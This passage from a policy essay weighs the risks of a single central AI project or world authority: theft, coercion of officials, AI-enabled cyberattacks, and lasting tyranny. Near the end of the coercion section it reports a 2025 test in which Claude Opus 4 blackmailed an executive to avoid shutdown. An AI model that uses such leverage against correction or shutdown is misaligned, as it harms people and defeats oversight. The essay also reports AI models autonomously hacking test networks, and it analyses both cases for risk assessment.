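Those odds understate the risk from three projects if one can defeat the others. If someone who seizes one project has a 20 per cent chance of using it to overcome the other two, the risk of total control is about 0.27 × 0.2, or 5 per cent, which is still half the risk for a single project. But if that chance is more than about 37 per cent, the single project becomes safer against seizure as well. Three projects therefore protect each other only while they are fairly evenly matched. If one has a decisive strategic advantage,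 the others give plotters more targets without adding protection.

People who worry mainly about a stolen pathogen design have a reason to want fewer projects, while those who worry mainly about a dictator have a reason to want more. Theft can also end a central authority's dominance by giving a rival the technology that dominance depended on. Theodore Hall, a Manhattan Project physicist who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, later said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly of the bomb, which he thought would be dangerous.

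### Better guards and more attackers

Supporters of a single project argue that it could afford better security. Forethought agrees that it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and closer help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it would probably attract stronger attacks, and before its defences were ready. A very large project might even have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

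The calculation for theft can include both better security and more attempts. Suppose that the 10 per cent risk at each of the three projects comes from ten serious attempts, each with about a 1 per cent chance of success. If the projects merge and all 30 attempts target the merged project, the risk is still 27 per cent. If better security halves each attempt's chance of success, the risk falls to about 15 per cent. But if the merged project also attracts twice as many attempts, the risk returns to 27 per cent, so merging reduces the risk only if security improves by more than the number of attempts grows.

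Which effect is larger probably depends on who is trying to steal the secrets. Forethought thinks a single project would be more likely to keep its secrets from small groups than from China, which is better equipped to overcome stronger security. The Manhattan Project fits this to some extent, since it lost secrets to the Soviet Union, a major power with committed sympathisers inside the laboratory.

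Merging national projects also combines their security mistakes. Klaus Fuchs was already spying for the Soviet Union when he worked on the British bomb project. He came to America after Britain and the United States agreed to combine their efforts, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. A world project would have to rely on background checks by many more governments, some of which might want their own spies inside it.

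### How AI is changing the attacker's means

Until recently, attacking a well-protected computer network required skilled people, who were always scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing how far AI models can replace them.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, though the network was weakly protected and nobody was defending it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed it in six of ten. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models could do was doubling every 4.7 months, and the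 latest models were ahead of that trend.

AISI then built a much harder test called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing secret research. Unlike the earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weaknesses for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which would be unlikely if its true success rate against this network were below about 78 per cent. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that its fastest run cost about $50.

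The attack was still easier than one on a real authority would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no person or AI system responded to the attack, and one of Windows' main password protections was off. A wrongly configured router also let the models pose as computers inside the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid detection by a good security team.

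The router also gives defenders reason to worry. Specialists spent five months building and securing the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, but they left an unintended opening. A world authority's network would be far larger, with many more places for such a mistake.

The low price may matter even more than the success rate, because it lets many more people try. The National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to reach about the same level during 2027, and their users can remove the safeguards. If this multiplied the serious attempts on every project by ten and defences stayed the same, the risk of theft from three separate projects in the earlier example would rise from 27 to 96 per cent. For a single project that began with ten attempts and a 10 per cent risk, the risk would rise to 65 per cent, which is still lower than for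 three projects, but theft would be likely.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before anyone attacks. That would help against hackers, but much less against someone like Fuchs, who had permission to see most of what he gave away.

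## How the members of a central authority can be coerced

Someone may be able to misuse a central authority's powers by threatening the people who hold them, without stealing those powers or taking over the whole institution. An authority acts only through its officials, and officials have families, secrets and reputations. The Foresight Institute therefore argues that even a benign world government would be open to extortion as long as its individual members were. Choosing kinder officials doesn't solve this problem, since kind people can also be coerced by threats to their children.

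How easily an institution can be coerced with threats depends on how many of its members have to give in, so a board can be much harder or much easier to coerce than its individual members.

### Silver or lead

Colombian drug cartels used to offer judges and officials a choice of "plata o plomo" (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this offer mathematically. The model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns, which officials face even in peaceful countries.

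In the model, an official earns a wage w. A pressure group wants a favour from him, and offers a bribe b if he agrees and a punishment p if he refuses. Agreeing costs him c, which stands for his guilt and the risk of getting caught. He gives in if

w + b − c ≥ w − p, which simplifies to b + p ≥ c.

Each unit of punishment the group threatens therefore reduces the bribe it has to pay by one unit. Threats also take few resources, because the group has to carry them out only against officials who refuse. In the model, some officials always refuse, for example because a journalist is watching them.

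Suppose that w is 100, c is 20, one official in five can't give in, and a bribe or punishment of size x costs the group x²/10 to deliver. The group does best with a threat of 16 and a bribe of 4. An official who agrees ends up with 100 + 4 − 20 = 84, and one who refuses ends up with 100 − 16 = 84. If the group could only bribe, it would have to pay 20, and the official would end up with 100 either way.

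The threat also affects who takes the job. Dal Bó and his co-authors assume that people apply if the office is worth at least as much to them as a private job, and that the most able applicant gets it. In this example, the person who takes office could earn 100 elsewhere if bribes alone are possible, but only 84 if threats are possible too. "Ability" here means earning power, so the model doesn't predict that the remaining applicants are dishonest.

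Officials attract more pressure when they control more. In the example, bribery alone is worthwhile only if the favour is worth at least 40 to the group, but the ability to make threats lowers that minimum to 8. The group therefore leaves an official alone if his favours are worth 7, but if a reform gives him control over favours worth 9, it starts to threaten him and the value of his job drops from 100 to 84. A world authority could grant favours worth far more than any such minimum. Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that wide discretion may also appeal to able people, because it gives them more freedom to use their skills.

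In the basic model, paying officials more doesn't protect them, because the wage cancels out of the decision to give in. In practice, pay does seem to matter. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and that criminals attacked them more as a result. Higher pay changed how politicians behaved in office but did not bring in better people. This fits a version of the model in which a corrupt official who gets caught loses his salary. A world authority that paid its members very well might therefore make them more honest but put them in more danger.

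Legal immunity has a similar drawback. In the model, it reduces corruption where courts are weak, because it protects honest officials from invented charges. Where courts work well, it increases corruption. The members of a world authority would probably need protection from hostile national prosecutors, but this would also shield them from honest prosecutors.

### Paying only for decisive votes

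Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2000) that a committee can be cheaper to influence than a single person. Giving power to a committee is therefore not a reliable precaution, even though an outsider would presumably have to bribe or threaten several people instead of one.

In his example, three neighbours jointly own a green space and vote on whether to sell it to a developer. Each of them would lose 100, say, from the sale, and a majority decides. The developer promises each neighbour 101 for a "yes" vote that proves decisive, meaning that exactly one of the other two also voted yes. Otherwise she pays nothing. Each neighbour then faces these results:

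| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | +1 |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 |

For each neighbour, voting yes is never worse than voting no and sometimes slightly better, so all three vote yes. Because the vote is unanimous, nobody's vote is decisive and the developer pays nothing. She can get the land this way even if it is worth only 10 to her and the neighbours lose 300 between them. A single owner would have refused anything below 100.

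The same method works with threats. Suppose a gang promises to kill any board member whose "no" vote blocks its plan. A member who expects the others to settle the matter loses nothing by voting yes, and one who might cast the deciding vote has a strong reason to vote yes, since a "no" could get them killed. If everybody votes yes, the gang gets its way without hurting anyone, and outsiders see only a unanimous vote.

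The trick depends on strong assumptions. Each neighbour has to believe that the developer would really pay, and to care only about the outcome and the money. If voting yes also brings each of them guilt or lost reputation equivalent to losing 10, the developer has to pay about 30 in total, which is still very little compared with the harm. Neighbours who can make binding agreements can protect themselves, for example by fining anyone who votes yes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* assumes that committee members settle on the joint response that suits them best, and under that assumption the buyer does have to pay. But bribing more members than necessary still lowers the price of each vote, because each vote is then less likely to change the result.

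Changing the voting rules helps too. If the sale needs all three votes, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to pay all three neighbours. If the votes are secret and she can see only the result, she has to compensate a majority, which means two neighbours out of three or five members on a board of nine. But secrecy also prevents the public from punishing members who vote badly. Dal Bó therefore favours secret votes in general elections but public ones in legislatures. For a world board, the choice would depend on whether threats against its members were a greater danger than too little public accountability.

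### A board of nine

Suppose a world authority has a board of nine, and each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in to a threat. If five votes are enough to act, the chance that coercers control a majority is about 0.09 per cent. If every member holds a veto, the chance that coercers control at least one veto is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 per cent.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that coercers can force action | Chance that coercers can block action |
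|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 61% | 1 in a billion |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | about 1 in 16,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 | about 1 in 330,000 | 5% |
| All 9 | 1 in a billion | 61% |

The table assumes that all the uncoerced members vote against the coercers. When the uncoerced members disagree, one coerced member may be enough to change the result.

A higher voting threshold makes wrongful action less likely but wrongful inaction more likely. Raising it from five votes to seven makes a forced action about 300 times less likely, but that chance was already tiny, and the chance of a blocked decision rises by about five percentage points. If coercers are equally likely to want either, the change is worthwhile only if a forced action would be more than about 59 times as bad as a blocked one. That may well be true of a decision to bomb a city, but it is probably false of a decision to inspect a laboratory suspected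 of making a pathogen, where delay could be fatal and a mistaken inspection would do little harm. One voting rule is therefore unlikely to suit all of a world authority's decisions.

The figure of 0.09 per cent assumes that members give in independently of each other, but a single campaign of threats can make many give in at once. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC ordered 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors to resign or face kidnapping or death. Dal Bó and colleagues report that within two months FARC had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned. That was 48 per cent of those threatened, and FARC had to carry out very few of its threats to achieve it.

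Suppose the board of nine has a 5 per cent chance of facing a campaign like this. Each member has a 48 per cent chance of giving in if the campaign happens and an 8 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each member's overall risk is still 10 per cent, but the chance that a majority gives in rises from 0.09 per cent to about 2.3 per cent, roughly 25 times higher. The chance that at least one member gives in falls from 61 to 55 per cent, because members now tend to give in together.

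Colombia's mayors were unusually exposed, since many worked in areas where the state could barely protect them. A world board would have much better guards but far fewer members, so a group could threaten the whole board by targeting only nine people.

### Attacks on Italian politicians

Some of the best data on threats against officials come from Italy. *Mafia, Elections and Violence against Politicians* (Daniele and Dipoppa, 2016) analyses 1,111 attacks, mostly on local politicians and officials, from 2010 to 2014, excluding 2012 because its records were poor. Two-thirds of the attacks were threatening letters or arson against cars or town halls, and only two were murders.

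Italian towns hold their elections at different times, so Daniele and Dipoppa could separate the effect of an election from that of the season. In Sicily, Calabria and Campania, where the mafias are strongest, the chance of an attack rose by about 9 percentage points in the 30 days after a local election, but it did not rise in other regions. The sample included only towns that suffered at least one attack, so the figure would be lower for a typical southern town. Few such cases reach court, so Daniele and Dipoppa inferred from the place and timing of the attacks that organised crime was responsible.

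The increase came mainly from towns that had elected a new government. A new mayor has to choose a team and present a programme within 45 days, and the criminals don't yet know how he will respond to pressure. By the same logic, the members of a world authority would be in most danger just after taking office.

No national politicians appear among the victims. Daniele and Dipoppa suggest that this is because they are better protected and the state would respond more strongly to an attack on one. This is encouraging for a world authority, but guards are not always enough. In 1992 the Sicilian Mafia killed Giovanni Falcone, the judge who had led the main case against it, by blowing up the motorway under his convoy.

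Older data include the murders of people in national politics. *Organized Crime, Violence, and Politics* (Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti, 2018) compiles a list of 452 people whom the Sicilian Mafia killed between 1945 and 2013, excluding members of criminal organisations. The Mafia murdered on average about 0.7 politicians, party workers or trade unionists a year, and about one more than usual in the year before a national election. Murders of police officers, judges and businesspeople did not rise significantly before elections.

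The timing may differ because the Mafia already knew which national parties opposed it, and could try to stop them from winning. Most local politicians belong to small lists with no connection to a national party, so criminals may wait to see who has won and what the winners want.

These murders seem to have worked. One more political murder in a town during the year before an election lowered the left's share of the vote there by about 2.4 percentage points. (The Mafia traditionally supported the centre-right.) Alesina and colleagues also counted how often members of parliament from Sicily mentioned organised crime in 8,833 speeches. The members tended to mention it more after other Mafia murders but less after political murders, especially if they belonged to the left. One more political murder before an election reduced mentions in the following parliament by one standard deviation, which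 is a large effect.

The size of that effect is uncertain because it comes from only 14 parliaments. A comparison of speeches in the weeks after each murder also suggests an effect, though a weaker one when each politician's speeches are compared only with that politician's other speeches. The politicians who fell silent were not the ones the Mafia had attacked, so if the finding is right, a single murder could frighten all nine members of a board at once.

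### Coercing member states

If an authority's members represent states, a coercer can also threaten those states. In November 1990 Yemen voted in the UN Security Council against authorising war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States cut off its aid to Yemen of about $70 million. The resolution passed by twelve votes to two, so Yemen's vote was not decisive, but the punishment was a warning to others. Members can also gain from their votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent on average while it held one of the Council's temporary seats.

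The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe a more modern means of coercion in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to join the network that most others already use. A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut off its opponents (the "chokepoint effect"). Users join because the network is convenient, and they may be unable to do without it by the time somebody uses it against them.

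Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government secretly demanded SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. SWIFT reconnected most of them after the nuclear agreement of 2015, but the United States left that agreement in 2018 and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. European governments had legal authority over SWIFT, and the European Union wanted to keep trading with Iran, but they could not prevent SWIFT from suspending several Iranian banks again.

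Cutting a country off from something it needs does not always make it give in. Russia went on fighting in Ukraine after the European Union removed seven of its banks from SWIFT in March 2022. It could still use other banks, its own messaging system and trade with China. A world authority might control the only legal source of something essential, such as advanced chips or synthetic DNA, leaving countries without such alternatives. Whoever controlled the supply could then coerce the member states and, through them, influence the authority's decisions.

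A state that controls hubs in payment and online networks can also use them against individual officials. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister and earlier authorised an investigation of American forces in Afghanistan. The French judge Nicolas Guillou described losing access to payment cards and online accounts, because so many of these services depend on American companies. The pressure did not immediately work. In July 2025 a panel of three judges, two of them under sanctions since June, refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrant.

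### If nobody is left outside

A defender of world government can object that most of these examples involve foreign governments, which a true world government would not face. This is partly right, because such a government would not have to fear invasion or sanctions by a rival state, and criminals could not hide from its police abroad.

A world government would have no foreign rivals, but people living under it could still coerce its officials. The Mafia, whose members are Italians, and FARC, whose members were mostly Colombians, both threatened officials in their own countries. Under a world government, criminal groups or factions that wanted a different policy could do the same, and a region could threaten to stop paying taxes or supplying food. Officials in one department could also blackmail those in another. None of these coercers would have a superpower's resources, but they could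 gain more than any government can offer today.

AI could make threats cheaper by searching stolen messages for embarrassing secrets or forging evidence of crimes. In the earlier example of the bribed official, halving the cost of threats would lower the smallest favour worth demanding from 8 to about 4.4. AI systems might also make threats of their own. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and newer models have since replaced it, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real use.

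Today's leaders can also be threatened. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters first cut President Gorbachev's telephone lines, including the one he needed to authorise a nuclear strike. They then demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers, and he refused.

If each of the nine nuclear states' leaders had a 10 per cent chance of giving in to a threat, the chance that at least one would do so would again be 61 per cent. For an extortionist who wanted somebody to launch a nuclear weapon, today's order would therefore be a much easier target than a world board that decided by majority. But hardly any extortionist wants a nuclear war. One who wanted to end weapons inspections everywhere, or to change a law for the whole world, would today have to coerce many governments separately, but under a world authority might need to coerce only five board members.

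Some threats to today's leaders are also useful, because nuclear governments refrain from attacking partly out of fear that another would retaliate. A world authority would not have that fear. If someone frightened its members into attacking a rebellious region, the region would have no nuclear ally to deter them.

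## What happens when the only authority fails

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge out of the capital within weeks. About a quarter of Cambodia's people had died in less than four years of Khmer Rouge rule. Vietnam was itself a communist dictatorship and acted mainly for its own security, but its invasion ended the killing. If a regime like the Khmer Rouge governed the whole world, the same death rate would kill two billion of today's eight billion people, well above Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe, and there would be no outside army to stop it.

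Outsiders also help in less violent ways, by taking in refugees, selling food to countries whose farming has collapsed, and showing people that other ways of living are possible. If a world authority failed, there would be nobody outside it to do any of this. How much that matters depends on whether the authority destroys everybody, slowly decays, pursues bad aims very efficiently or becomes a lasting tyranny.

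### Collective suicide

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compares a world government to a person whose mood changes every month. If a single suicidal month is fatal, the monthly risk must be below about one in 1,400 for the person to have an even chance of living 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Hanson is thinking of a future of trillions of years, so a world government able to destroy everybody would have to get through far more changes of mood than any person does.

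One of his readers calculated that if a world government had the same suicide rate as individuals, 13.42 per 100,000 a year, it would have a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Nobody knows whether a government's rate would be anything like a person's. The calculation mainly illustrates that a small annual risk adds up to a large one if it continues unchanged for long enough, which is also true in a world of many governments.

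Another reader replied that governments change mood more slowly than individuals, because a new mood has to last for years before it produces a majority in a legislature. A third pointed out that most mass suicides in history followed a lost battle. In Guadeloupe in 1802, for example, Louis Delgrès and several hundred followers blew themselves up rather than surrender to Napoleon's troops. A world government would have no foreign army to surrender to.

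The Xhosa of southern Africa may be a closer parallel. In 1856 and 1857 most of them killed their cattle because they believed a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved. But a minority refused to obey, and the prophecy didn't spread to other peoples.

Subordinates can also refuse a ruler's orders. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining factories, bridges and railways in March 1945, many officials and officers obstructed him, including armaments minister Albert Speer. Such refusals support the reply to Hanson as long as governments depend on people to carry out orders. AI systems that obeyed a single ruler would remove this protection and would also make a coup easier.

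Whether one government is more dangerous than several depends on what each of them can destroy. Suppose five governments each have the suicide rate in the reader's calculation. If each can destroy only its own people, the chance that all five do so in a century is less than one in two billion. If each can destroy everybody, the chance that at least one does is 6.5 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for a single government. Some of Hanson's readers thought the United States and Russia could already destroy everybody, and saw this as a reason to want a world government. According to another reader, Hanson doesn't seem to believe that several governments can destroy humanity today. If Hanson is right, a world government that could do so would be a new danger.

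A world government might not need anything like today's nuclear arsenals, which exist to deter rivals, but it would still have to arm the forces that keep everybody else disarmed. In a world with engineered pathogens, its defensive laboratories might also hold the means of mass destruction, even if it had no nuclear weapons.

### Decay and bad aims

In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also considers slower kinds of failure. He observes that some systems keep renewing themselves while others decay. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, but individual firms grow more slowly as they age. Large computer programs become so tangled after years of changes that their owners eventually discard them and write new ones. Legal systems and empires seem to decay in similar ways. In many of these cases, renewal comes from replacing the old unit with a new one, which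 would be difficult if a single government controlled everything that might replace it.

Hanson is unsure whether a world government would decay, and asks whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent this. He cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and others, which found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Those states had neighbours ready to conquer them once they weakened. A world government would have no such neighbours, so it could become just as weak and last much longer.

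A world government might also collapse quickly. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expected a first attempt to promise more than it could deliver and make people visibly worse off, so that many would vow never to try again. Such a government would also have no foreign enemy to make its citizens loyal. People could recover from this failure, provided that it did not end in a civil war with advanced weapons. But Hanson warned in the same post that a harmful world government could more easily preserve itself, because it would face no outside threats.

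He later became more worried about a government that works well. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, a system he devised in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He thinks this might make governments competent enough to run the world. If people gave such a government the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping them content, it might prevent any rival from arising while the population gradually died out. This would not require malice, and better administration would make the problem worse.

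### Why totalitarian governments have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines lasting tyranny in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He writes that totalitarian governments require enormous violence because they try to remake their people, not merely rule them. In the twentieth century they killed over 100 million civilians, about 65 million of them in Maoist China.

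The worst of these governments did not last long, which Caplan thinks was largely luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure even while millions of their people starved. The decisive changes came under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping gave farming back to families, and Mikhail Gorbachev began reforms that ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union. Conditions were better at these times than they had been under Stalin and Mao, but the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

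Caplan thinks senior officials in totalitarian regimes lost faith in their own system mainly because freer countries existed, and they saw that people there were richer and happier. A government can try to prevent this by cutting off contact, as North Korea has done, but it then stops learning from foreigners and may fall so far behind that other countries can easily overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no other system to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anybody.

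This explanation is plausible but based on very few cases. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation, because the events were closely connected. North Korea fits the explanation only in part. Its rulers have passed power from father to son twice, despite rich and free South Korea next door, so a free rival doesn't always bring down a tyranny, even after three generations.

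Rivals can also help a tyrant. Caplan cites George Orwell's suggestion in *1984* that hostile totalitarian states would help keep each other in power, because each could use its enemies to keep its own people fervent. When Caplan summarised his chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader argued that governments often ignore their constitutions already, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Another reader replied that a despot in a world federation would have no foreign threat to use as the usual excuse for emergency powers. Both could be right, in which case tyranny would be harder to establish in a world without foreign countries, but easier to maintain once established.

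Caplan worries less about surveillance than about other technologies that could help a dictator. Ordinary citizens rarely threatened these governments, and after Stalin's death the Soviet authorities could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to the system came from party members who hid their doubts until they reached the top, and watching people's behaviour would do little to expose them. Brain scans or genetic tests that identified doubters would be far more useful to a dictator. A treatment for ageing would be too, because he would then need no successor.

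Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. Together they imply that he gives the world no more than about a 20 per cent chance of coming under a single government. They also make unification by far the largest risk factor he considers. Cheap genetic screening for personality, for example, raises his estimate only to 10 per cent, and only if governments regulate it extensively.

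Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin as a democracy, and that the danger was that it might later become totalitarian. He thought it highly implausible that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others, because rivals would soon have the technology too. Anyone who now thinks this is possible has to add it to Caplan's estimate of the risk of global totalitarianism.

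### Losing the right to leave

Ilya Somin, a law professor who favours open borders, opposes world government because people could not escape it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that emigrating is often a better way to choose a government than voting. One vote almost never changes an election's result, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy. People deciding where to live will get the government they choose, so they have good reason to learn about it.

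Emigration also puts pressure on governments. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before 1961, when it built the Berlin Wall because it could not sustain the loss. A world government would not face this pressure, because its citizens would have no other country to move to.

Somin concedes that a world government might open the borders between its regions, which would let people move more freely than they can now. That would help people escape a bad regional government, but it would not help if the bad policy came from the centre.

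Somin also argues that a small yearly risk of dictatorship adds up. He says that if a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the risk over a century would be 37 per cent. The correct figure is 63 per cent, since 37 per cent is the chance that it would remain a democracy (0.99^100). Somin thinks the yearly risk could be higher than 1 per cent, because most of the world's people have little or no experience of living in a stable democracy. Yet he guesses that the chance of a world government becoming fully totalitarian within a century or two is far below 50 per cent.

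### Lock-in through AI

Advanced AI could solve the succession problem without brain scans or a cure for ageing. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same aims for millions of years. A human ruler's aims change as he ages and are lost when he dies, but a digital system can keep many exact copies of its aims and repair any that no longer match the rest. If the original instructions were unclear in a new situation, the institution could restart an old copy of the system that first held them and ask it what they meant. AI systems could also replace the party officials whose private doubts ended earlier tyrannies.

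The argument assumes that somebody knows how to give an AI system stable aims and that no outside power interferes. A world authority would come closer to guaranteeing the second condition than any state can today. The same technology could lock in a constitution with free elections, but a mistake in that constitution might then be as hard to correct as a dictatorship would be to remove.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also warns that totalitarians might capture institutions built to prevent the misuse of technology. It says permanent totalitarianism is not particularly likely, partly because the regime would have to overcome resistance from the rest of the world. That reason applies to a national regime but not to a world government, which would already rule the rest of the world.

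Specialists in AI take the concentration of power about as seriously as they take races. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. Those with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity over the next five years on a scale of 1 to 5 and estimated its chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

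| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe on present policies | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The centralisation of power ranked fourth for severity, but the gap between first and fourth is too small to mean much. Of all the experts, 23.5 per cent put it among their top three concerns, a larger share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. They also expected precautions to reduce the danger from competition by more than the danger from centralised power. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, so concentration of power reinforces itself.

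In these ratings, the experts were judging how AI might concentrate power and wealth in a few groups, most obviously the owners of powerful systems, not the risk from world government. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was also far lower than Bostrom's, since a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy would each count. The 18 per cent therefore does not measure the risk of permanent tyranny.

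### How much risk of tyranny would be worth taking

Suppose that there are five great powers, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of them does so in a century is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. A single authority with the same 0.1 per cent would have a 90 per cent chance. But it might also become a permanent tyranny. If the yearly chance of that is t, the authority does exactly as well as the five powers when

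0.999 × (1 − t) = 0.999^5.

This makes t about 0.4 per cent a year, or 33 per cent over a century. Abolishing four of the five sources of catastrophe is worth it if the risk of permanent tyranny is smaller than the combined risk from those four.

Somin and Caplan both oppose world government, but their figures fall on different sides of this line. Somin's illustrative 1 per cent a year is well above it, assuming the dictatorship would be permanent. Caplan's 25 per cent, spread over a thousand years of world government, is about 0.03 per cent a year, which is far below it. On these assumptions, Caplan's own estimate favours the world government he opposes.

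Caplan would presumably reject the figure for catastrophes. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that of all the horrors in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, only nuclear war gave him pause. Given his estimate of the risk of tyranny, five independent powers are the better choice if each has less than about a one in 14,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Much of his dispute with Bostrom may therefore be about how dangerous the present order is, rather than how dangerous a world government would be.

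The calculation treats permanent tyranny and catastrophe as equally bad. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, while other people would rather live under a tyranny than die. Counting only whichever disaster comes first in the century, the break-even risk changes as follows:

| How bad permanent tyranny is | Break-even risk per year | The same risk over a century |
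|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as the catastrophe | 1.2% | 70% |
| Equally bad | 0.4% | 33% |
| Twice as bad | 0.18% | 16% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.03% | 3% |

The comparison also depends on the catastrophe. Civilisation might recover within a few generations from the death of 15 per cent of humanity, but by definition it would never recover from a permanent tyranny. People who care mostly about the distant future should therefore use one of the lower rows for a catastrophe of that size, and perhaps the second row for extinction.

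If people could reverse most tyrannies, a much higher risk might be acceptable. If nine in ten eventually ended and only the permanent ones counted, the authority could have a 4 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny each year and still break even. But the chance of at least one tyranny in the century would then be 98 per cent, and it would be absurd to count temporary tyrannies such as Mao's as harmless.

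The five powers' risks may not be independent either. If half of each power's 0.1 per cent came from a common cause, that half would count once instead of five times. The combined risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent a year, and the break-even risk of tyranny from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. Rivalry between the powers would raise the break-even risk. If each of the ten pairs of powers also had a 0.02 per cent chance a year of starting a war that ruined everyone, the figure would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. This assumes that a world authority would abolish such wars rather than turn them into civil wars.

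### When other states are a useful reserve

Opponents of centralisation often describe independent states as a reserve in case one of them fails. For example, the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly, caused a famine that killed about 30 million people, nearly 5 per cent of the population. Other countries had not adopted Mao's farming policies, so they still had grain to sell, and from 1961 China bought large amounts from Canada and Australia. These imports came too late to prevent the famine but helped to end it. If one authority had imposed the same policies everywhere, no country would have had a surplus, and the same death rate across today's world population would kill about 370 million people.

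The reserve would also protect the world against tyrannies that arise separately. If each of five powers had a 33 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny within a century, the chance that all five did would be about 0.4 per cent. That figure assumes the powers don't conquer or imitate each other. Fascism and communism both spread across borders, sometimes by force and sometimes because people admired them.

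How much a backup authority helps in a pandemic depends on how fast and how visibly the disease spreads. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had recorded fewer than 30 deaths from Covid-19 by the middle of 2021. It could do this because it didn't need anyone else's permission. But if an engineered virus spread for months before anybody fell ill, it would already be in every country by the time the first border closed.

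If a weapon can ruin everyone, having more states provides no backup, because no power would survive to help. Each new owner is another government that might use the weapon, lose it or set it off by accident.

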